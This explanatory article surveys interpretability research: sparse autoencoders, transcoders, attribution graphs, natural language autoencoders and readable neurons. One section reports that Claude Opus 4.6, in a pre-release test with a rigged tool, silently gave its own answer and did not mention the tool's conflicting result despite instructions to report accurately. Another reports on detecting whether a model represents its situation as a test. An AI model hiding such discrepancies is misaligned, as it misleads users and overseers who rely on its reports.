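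One latent in the trained model's SAE fires on plural nouns such as "dogs". When researchers set it to its value in the matching singular sentence, the model shifted towards singular verbs. The SAE had therefore learned a feature that the model uses.

They also found a latent that reliably made the model prefer plural verbs when turned up at the end of a prompt. But in sentences such as "The dog that the women see", it tracked whether the second noun was singular or plural, so the model could not have been using it to make the verb agree with "dog". Researchers who had only intervened on this latent might have concluded that it explained the agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore require a latent to take clearly different values in the relevant singular and plural sentences as well as to change the output.

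### Different runs, different latents

If SAEs found the model's own features, separate training runs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed used to initialise them. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

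In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but not all. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features.

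How much two runs share depends on the design. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and previous studies of smaller dictionaries of that kind for GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in both runs. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the original Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries are weaker evidence than they look.)

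The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the references did, but very few of their latents matched the references' latents by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

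| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents matching the reference | ReLU latents matching the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

An SAE can thus learn to reconstruct activations long before its latents stabilise, though Ghosh and colleagues note that it finds rough counterparts earlier. Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for two thirds of the BatchTopK latents, but the paired directions had an average similarity of only 0.45.

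Some of those counterparts may match only because both runs started from the same random weights. The paper lists three example pairs from ReLU SAEs, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. In one of these pairs, a latent for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions corresponds to one for mathematical formatting. If the runs did share starting weights, SAEs with different seeds would probably match even less often than the table suggests.

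More data brings an SAE closer to the reference, but the reference is only another SAE. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs with enough data will find the same latents under certain conditions, one of which is that all SAEs with the lowest possible loss have the same latents. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for real activations.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary can also change what the latents stand for. A small dictionary might have one latent for animals, while a larger one might have separate latents for lions, horses and dogs but none for animals in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. It need not be a mistake, since a model can represent both the category and its members, but the number of latents then depends on the dictionary and doesn't measure how many animal features the model has.

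In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing where a more specific one applies. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which one latent is for words that start with L and another is for the token "lion". Suppose the model represents "lion" with two directions at right angles, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. As with the blue squares in Chughtai and Bushnaq's example, the sparsity penalty is lower if a single "lion" latent covers both directions. The general latent then fires on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion".

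Automated interpretation would probably miss the exception, because "words that start with L" correctly describes the passages on which the latent fires. A tester would notice the problem only by trying a passage containing "lion", and if one passage in 10,000 contains the word, 50 random passages have a 0.5% chance of including it. The explained variance doesn't fall either, because the "lion" latent supplies the missing part. But someone who switched off the general latent to test whether the model uses first letters would get the wrong answer for the word "lion".

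Training on more data does not seem to fix absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often did better than the reference SAEs on a standard measure of absorption. Absorption is probably not the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, although they warn that their measure may not suit SAEs trained on MLPs.

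In 2025, Leask and colleagues concluded from such problems that SAE latents are not canonical units, meaning that they do not form a unique and complete list of a model's basic parts. Paulo and Belrose cite the group's finding that a "meta-SAE" can break latents down further. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rest of the evidence, which is that latents vary with dictionary size and that researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries.

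Paulo and Belrose similarly see the search for features as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which we can divide again. That may be the right way to think about SAEs, but models could still have basic units. In the experiments with planted features, the basic units existed by construction, yet three of the four designs missed most of them.

### Stable latents and shared subspaces

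The best defence of SAEs against the problem of seeds comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionary was half the size of the one they used for Pythia-160M.

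The stable latents, which kept reappearing, fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both explained variance and the model's predictions. Many unstable latents seemed to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively.

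Most of what an SAE explains on ordinary text may be reproducible even if a large share of its latents are not.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that different runs often describe the same part of activation space in different ways. Suppose a feature fills ten dimensions evenly, and two SAEs each cover it with 40 latents that point in random directions within those dimensions. A latent in one SAE then has only about a 28% chance of having a match in the other. On the circle discussed earlier, seven evenly spaced latents would always have matches, because no point on the circle is more than 26 degrees from the nearest latent. The explanation therefore works best for features with many dimensions. Massive activations, which can take up most of an SAE's active latents, may be another source of instability.

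The evidence for shared subspaces is good but weaker than the term suggests. The directions of the unstable latents effectively spread over about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (the stable ones spread over 80%). Any two subspaces of that size must overlap in more than 130 dimensions, so some overlap between runs proves little. The stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents by their directions worked about equally well on another's.

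Researchers can also make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

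A description doesn't have to be unique to be useful. A captain can steer using a ship's latitude and longitude or its distance and bearing from a port. Solinsky and Pakhomov's latent for plural nouns is informative because it responds to plurals and changes the verb. It would still be informative if another training run had divided plural nouns into people and animals.

Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to conclude that a model lacks a feature. If a latent appears in only 5% of training runs, researchers would need about 45 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one SAE fell only slowly as they added runs, and the curve they fitted levelled off above zero.

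## From features to explanations of behaviour

Suppose an SAE reproduces an activation well and its latents are the model's own features. To explain why the model answered "Paris", we would still have to describe what each active latent responds to and trace how those latents led to the answer. Both steps can lose much of what the reconstruction captured.

### Testing a description

Researchers can use detection or simulation to score the descriptions that automated interpretation produces. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and has to pick out the passages that activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. In simulation scoring, the language model has to predict how strongly the latent fires on a token, and researchers compare its predictions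 with the real strengths.

A description based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly can be wrong about those that activate it more weakly. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that latents often fired on one text but not on another that fitted the latent's interpretation equally well. A supposed flower latent might respond to a description of one kind of flower but not another. To measure the problem, the researchers had Claude write pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a given concept, such as photosynthesis or a string of bad luck. When a latent fired on only one sentence of a pair, they showed Claude the passages that activated the latent most strongly and asked it to guess which sentence the latent had fired on.

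They averaged the results in two ways, once counting every guess equally and once weighting each guess by how strongly the latent had fired. Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 in ten cases, all about roses, and at strength 1 in 90 others with no obvious theme. If Claude took it for a rose latent, it would get the strong cases right and half of the weak ones by luck. Its accuracy would be 55% if every case counted equally, but (100 + 45)/190 = 76% if each case were weighted by strength.

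The higher figure has some merit because the ten strong cases account for 92% of the latent's total squared strength, and so for most of what it adds to the reconstruction. But in 90% of all the cases where the latent fired, nobody could say why.

The Anthropic researchers already expected a lower SAE loss to mean better features, so they kept the tests whose scores improved as the loss fell. High scores on these tests are therefore not independent evidence for that expectation.

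Descriptions can also be too broad. The description of one latent for Qwen3 4B covered all English contractions ending in "n't". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the latent on new sentences and found that it fired only on "can't", not on "won't" or "don't". A passage with "can't" fits both the broad description and the narrow one, so the passages that activated the latent most strongly would not have shown the mistake on their own.

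In Han and colleagues' system, a language model proposes several descriptions of a latent, writes sentences that should activate it if a description is right, and revises the descriptions after seeing the results. They compared its descriptions with the standard ones on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, using ten latents from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the new descriptions raised the accuracy of predictions on existing text only from 0.64 to 0.71, but raised the score for writing new text that activates the latent from 0.30 to 0.59. At one layer of Qwen3 4B, both sets of descriptions scored 0.65 on prediction, but the new ones scored 0.23 on writing text, against 0.12 for the standard ones. Descriptions with similar prediction scores can therefore differ greatly on the writing test, and even the better ones often failed it.

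### Rewriting one layer in words

We can also test descriptions of latents by running the language model with activations predicted from them. Paulo and Belrose tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They first replaced the layer's MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input using 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. They then replaced the latents' real activations with predictions from Llama 3 8B, which used each latent's description and the text so far to rate from zero to ten how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. The transcoder's decoder turned these predictions into an output for the layer, and the rest of Pythia ran as usual.

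With the real strengths, Pythia's loss rose to that of an early version trained on only 25% of the data. With the predicted strengths, it rose to that of a version trained on 10% to 15%, which was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. In this test, then, the descriptions preserved almost nothing of what the layer contributes. Paulo and Belrose got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream instead of a transcoder.

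The main problem was false alarms. When a latent was inactive, Llama correctly predicted this only about 80% of the time. Each token has 32,736 inactive latents and only 32 active ones, so this error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms per token. Even 99% accuracy on inactive latents would produce over 300. To keep false alarms down to the number of active latents, accuracy on inactive latents would have to be about 99.9%.

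A detection test can't show this problem clearly, because half of its passages activate the latent. A description that was right about 80% of active passages and 80% of inactive ones would score 80%. But if descriptions this accurate were used to switch latents on in the running model, where very few are active at once, only about one in 250 of those switched on would be correct.

Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by matching how often each latent was predicted to fire to how often it really fires. If a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, for example, they kept the highest 0.1% of its predictions, set the rest to zero, and adjusted the sizes of those they kept to match the real strengths. Pythia performed as if it had barely been trained without this correction. The correction removed most of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions.

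The descriptions did contain some useful information. The researchers could not set the correction precisely because they used 10,000 tokens, on which an average latent fires only about ten times. When they matched the predictions to the real distribution of strengths on the test prompts, the rewritten model did better than one with the MLP's output set to zero. Replacing only the latents with the best descriptions also helped, but when they chose the latents at random, the predictions did more damage than setting those latents to zero.

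The experiment used short descriptions and a fairly small predictor. Longer descriptions and a stronger predictor would probably do better, but they would require more computation. Predicting every latent on 10,000 tokens already took 327 million predictions for one layer of a very small model. Paulo and Belrose didn't try to rewrite every layer because they expected this to make the model completely unusable.

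### How researchers trace a computation

If we had perfect descriptions of the latents at two layers, we would still need to know how the earlier ones affect the later ones. With SAEs, this is hard because an MLP's neurons lie in between, and each neuron can respond to many latents at once. A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the neurons with latents. If an earlier latent has strength *fᵢ* and direction *dᵢ*, and a later latent reads its input with weights *wⱼ*, the direct contribution from one to the other is

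*fᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *wⱼ*)

The inner product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, and only the strength changes. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, interpretable and faithful to the original model as SAEs.

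In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to all the MLPs of an 18-layer model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which the latents at each layer read that layer's MLP input and help predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Substituting these predictions for every MLP output gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

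The replacement model often behaves differently from the original, because errors at early layers affect everything that follows. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the two models had the same most likely next token for 50% of prompts, according to a third-party summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. This doesn't mean that the latents explain half of the model, because some next tokens are so predictable that a poor replacement would get them right, and some mismatches are trivial, as when the original gives two words almost the same probability. The replacement model also uses the original's attention, which contributes to every match.

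To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this model adds back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Its output on that prompt then matches the original model's exactly, however inaccurate the transcoder is. These differences appear in the analysis as error nodes, which affect the output but have no description.

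Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each token, latent and error node on every latent and output it feeds into. Researchers can add these effects up because the analysis fixes the attention patterns at their values for the prompt, which makes the interactions between latents linear.

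In an invented example, a model answers "Paris". An earlier latent for France contributes 1.2 to the input of a later latent for French cities, a latent for capitals contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes 0.4. These total 2.1, and an offset of −0.6 brings the French-city latent's strength to 1.5. This latent adds 3.0 to the model's score for "Paris", and another error node adds 1.0 directly.

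A quarter of the score therefore comes directly from an error node. The other three quarters come through the French-city latent, but 0.4/2.1, or 19%, of that latent's input also comes from an error node. If we divide the credit in proportion to the inputs, named latents account for 0.75 × 0.81, or about 61%, of the score. The unexplained share grows as the chain gets longer. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the input at each of five steps, we could trace only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the final effect back to named latents.

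However, a graph with low error can still show the wrong steps. Suppose an early MLP combines "France" and "capital" into a feature for the French capital, and a later MLP uses that feature to produce "Paris". A cross-layer transcoder could learn a single early latent that fires when "France" and "capital" occur together and writes "Paris" directly into the later MLP's output. This needs one active latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty could favour it. The output would be correct, but the graph would show one step where the model took two.

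Researchers can test a graph by changing the strength of a latent and checking whether the original model's output changes as the graph predicts. If it does, the latent's effect is real, though the model may produce that effect through steps missing from the graph.

Groups at EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have since replicated and extended the method, as a joint report on Neuronpedia describes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in many situations. In one, the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", were already active before the model started writing that line.

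### Why the model answered 491

An example from 2026 shows what a graph can explain and what it leaves open. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

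Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to investigate the answer in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the problem, so it had computed at least part of the answer before using the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. When the model produced its final answer, it attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result, and gave an answer ending in 91.

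This explains why the model ignored the tool. It predicts, for example, that weakening the "ends in 91" features would make the model more likely to answer 492. But it doesn't show how the model arrived at 91, and a feature for the last two digits doesn't explain the 4. The graph also doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, when it could have answered 491 and added that the tool gave a different answer.

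It also doesn't explain why the model attended more strongly to its own answer, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. In principle, we can break down attention too. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is an inner product of two vectors, each a linear function of one token's activation. If each activation is a sum of 60 latents and an error, the score is a sum of 61 × 61, or 3,721, terms. The largest terms would show which pairs of latents made the model attend to 491. But a model computes such a score for every pair of tokens in every attention head, and about 3% of the terms in each score would involve an error vector.

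### Descriptions that have to reproduce the activation

In an SAE, descriptions come after training, so nothing in training makes the latents easy to describe. Another approach is to have a language model turn the activation directly into text. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team tried a simple version on single latents. They replaced the X in "The meaning of the word X is" with a latent's direction and let the model continue. For a latent that fires on "big", the model wrote "big". For one that fires on "sheet" in the context of spreadsheets, it described a thin, flat piece of material. For a latent that fires on Michael Jordan's surname, the closest it came was "he is the greatest of all time".

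Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for this task. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation accurately.

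The two copies can't do this at first, so the researchers had Claude read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be representing at the end of each one, then trained both copies on these guesses. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%, depending on the model.

These scores are close to the explained variance of many SAEs, but they are harder to achieve because all the information has to pass through words. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, replacing the latents' strengths with predictions from descriptions destroyed most of what the transcoder had preserved. An NLA's score already includes the loss from converting information to words. But its reconstructor is a large language model, which can learn to extract information from a text that a human reader would miss.

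The text might therefore contain a private code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the text, paraphrased them or translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But that meaning is often false. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing the couplet about the rabbit, the NLA's text referred to a sentence about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such sentence. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64% for statements about themes, 28% for statements about particular people or things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the text for its themes and trusting a statement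 more if it recurs over several tokens.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes an experiment that separates explained variance from truth. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's best guesses, as usual. The other started from statements that Claude was told to make false but related to the text. Another Claude model judged the statements, and the table shows the results at the end of training.

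| Starting examples | Explained variance | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 68% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reproduced the activations almost equally well, although one of them made hardly any true statements. At the start of training, 21% of the ordinary NLA's statements were true, and training reduced that share. The model and the training set were small, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true statements. But its explained variance was lower, at 61%, which also suggests that a high explained variance is weak evidence that the text is true.

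A likely reason is that a few facts are enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Even when Claude invented things, it usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained to write only about the end of the passage still explained 67% of the variance. False statements can also help if they are related to the text. For example, the reconstructor can learn to get something useful from "This passage is about a Portuguese fishing village" even when the village is Spanish.

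Statements about the model's internal state are harder to check than statements about the text, which we can check by reading it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether methods of this kind provide any information that is available only from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of the statements by editing them. They changed the rabbit in the NLA's text to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The second line of the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no such effect on Opus 4.6.

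Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also examined whether the model was representing its situation as a test. The NLA's text indicated this for 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, such references became less frequent or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations. This is good evidence that the text reflects something in the activations.

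But the NLA can also miss things that the model states openly. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the model's output would have. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even for tokens right next to the model's statement, the NLA's text did not mention a test.

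An NLA describes one activation at a time and can't show how the model computed it, but it can help researchers decide where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples explained the behaviour, so the researchers didn't need to trace a circuit. For the answer of 491, they used the NLA to form a hypothesis and the attribution graph to test it.

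NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens of text to describe each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A small share of the activity with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens and uses it to measure how much of a model's activity consists of words that the model could readily produce. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final activations on the same and later tokens, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. From this average they derived one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to say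 "soccer" now or later.

They then described each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 were typically active above the level expected by chance. Together, these directions explained at most 10% of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. By the measure used for SAEs, this description of the model would be a failure.

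Yet some behaviour depends heavily on this small part. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They repeated the experiment with vectors that represent whole concepts, splitting each into the part that the word directions could express and the rest. The expressible part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. The researchers had scaled both parts to the same size, so the result shows that the directions differ in their effect, but not that the smaller part would have so large an effect at its natural size.

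They therefore also removed the ten most active word directions on each token across a range of layers. With the heaviest version, the model's accuracy on questions that require it to combine two facts without writing out its reasoning fell from near 100% to almost zero. It also became much worse at translating and summarising. But it could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, and most of its next-token predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

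The share of the model that these directions explain therefore depends on the behaviour. They account for less than 10% of the variance, yet they seem indispensable for silent two-step reasoning, though they hardly matter for classifying sentiment. Even for the reasoning, they may be only part of the explanation, because they show which intermediate answers the model has reached, such as "nine" on the way to calculating 3² − 2, but the steps that produce those answers may lie in the rest of the activity.

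The method also covers only concepts that have their own token, and it gives no clear results in roughly the first third of the layers. It misses most of what an SAE finds, since only a small fraction of SAE latents have directions close to the word directions. Most of the others track things like syntax, which the model uses constantly but rarely writes about.

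## Neurons as the unit instead of learned features

SAEs, transcoders and natural language autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to describe another network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these extra networks may be unnecessary, because most neurons in modern language models, about 90% by his estimate, are readable as they are. He had earlier helped persuade the field of the opposite. He co-wrote the 2020 article that made polysemantic neurons well known, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

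Neurons avoid several of the problems with SAEs. They reproduce an MLP's activity exactly, leaving no error vector. Researchers who study the same model also study the same neurons, with no dictionary size or random seed to choose. But because the reproduction is exact, neurons explain 100% of the variance even if nobody understands any of them. The only share worth reporting is therefore the share of neurons that someone can describe, which depends heavily on what counts as a description.

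### From 1.7% to 90%

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata calls this the project's most generous measure.

A neuron can fail such a test even if it has only one meaning. Suppose a neuron fires at full strength on one token in 1,000, and its description picks out all of these tokens plus an equal number on which the neuron is silent. The best prediction is then half strength on every token picked out, which explains just under half of the variance. A neuron with one meaning would therefore be classed as unreadable because its description covered twice as many tokens as it should. The 1.7% figure depends on the quality of GPT-4's descriptions as well as on GPT-2's neurons.

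The Hindustan Times reported in 2026 that Cammarata had since re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The increase must come from the tools and the criterion, because the model is the same and the margin of error for a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points. Applying the 2023 criterion to descriptions written with the 2026 tools would show how much of the increase is due to better tools.

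The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, and it counts poles instead of neurons. GPT-2's neurons can't fall much below zero (the minimum is about −0.17), so in practice only their high values matter. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input, so the result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end of this range is a pole. A neuron that responded to Colorado at one end and to cookery at the other would have two poles with one job each, although many people would call the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one main job, between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

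| Readable share | Model | What is counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short description captures over half of the variance |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons chosen at random | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that these numbers depend on the depth of the layer, on what counts as one thing, and above all on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Including weaker activations mostly adds related meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines. When Cammarata looked more closely at some small sets of neurons,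 counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

The threshold can change the verdict on a single neuron. Suppose that a neuron fires on 6,400 tokens out of a million:

| What it fires on | Tokens | Strength | Share of total squared strength |
|---|---|---|---|
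| "diy" | 100 | 10 | 48% |
| "do it yourself" | 300 | 4 | 23% |
| No clear theme | 6,000 | 1 | 29% |

The description "diy" captures about 48% of the variance, so the neuron fails the 2023 test. Adding "do it yourself" to the description raises this to about 71%, and the neuron passes. An auditor who ignores firings with a strength below 5 finds one meaning, but lowering the cutoff to 3 adds a second, related one. If every firing counts equally, 94% of them have no clear theme.

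In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the essay is an important advance, but he stresses that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. Cammarata changed the model, the tools, the criterion and the thing being counted between the two figures.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had looked at the images that activate it hundreds of times before he asked what they might all have in common. He now thinks it is a V shape.

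Images other than cats and cars also support this reading. The neuron fires for V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The Hindustan Times adds that it fires for pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann. Someone who thought of it as a neuron for cats and cars would have had no reason to try a pool table. Still, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, as HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports. A stricter test would measure how much of the neuron's variance "V shape" predicts on new images, which is close to what the 2023 project required of GPT-4's descriptions.

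A neuron can certainly look polysemantic because the observer has the wrong concept. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two unrelated numbers, *x* and *y*, by using the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

Some of the network's neurons respond to *x* + *y*. Each of these neurons has one meaning, the sum, but a researcher who varied one number at a time might conclude that it has two, because it fires when *x* is large and also when *y* is large. The network has no superposition, since it represents just two quantities.

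Cammarata doesn't claim that every neuron reduces to one concept in this way. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training. Each new meaning is related to the one before it, but the last may have little in common with the first. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

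Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that are now standard, he found that 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been full of arbitrary mixtures instead. These results count against superposition as the main cause of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, but they come from image models, and Cammarata himself judged which neurons were interpretable.

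Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with one meaning. IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The neuron for "iy" shows why this is hard to settle. Anyone who knows how the neuron developed can connect "iy" to "do it yourself" in two steps, but almost any two things can be connected in enough steps. A comparison with random combinations of neurons would help by showing how often an auditor finds a single theme when there is no particular reason to expect one. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison in image models and found that single neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations.

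Part of the disagreement is about the word "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria researchers use for it: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or it doesn't split into smaller parts. The neuron in our table has a short description ("diy, abbreviated or written out"), but it splits easily into two parts. It plays one causal role if later layers treat the abbreviation and the full phrase the same way.

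### Goodfire's companion study

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. In this study, "one meaning" is therefore closest to "one causal role".

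Their conclusion is more modest than the essay's. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that matters far more than the others, but they say some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

They first asked how much of the neurons' activity the model needs. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in the expert MLPs on each run of the model, its loss rose by 2.9%. The 92.2% is a share of neuron values, so it measures how much activity one might ignore, not how much anyone has explained. They kept the exact values of the other 7.8% instead of replacing them with descriptions. The 2.9% increase also matters, because on the illustrative curve that we used for compute equivalent, a developer could reach the higher loss with 1.029⁻²⁰, or about 56%, of the training compute.

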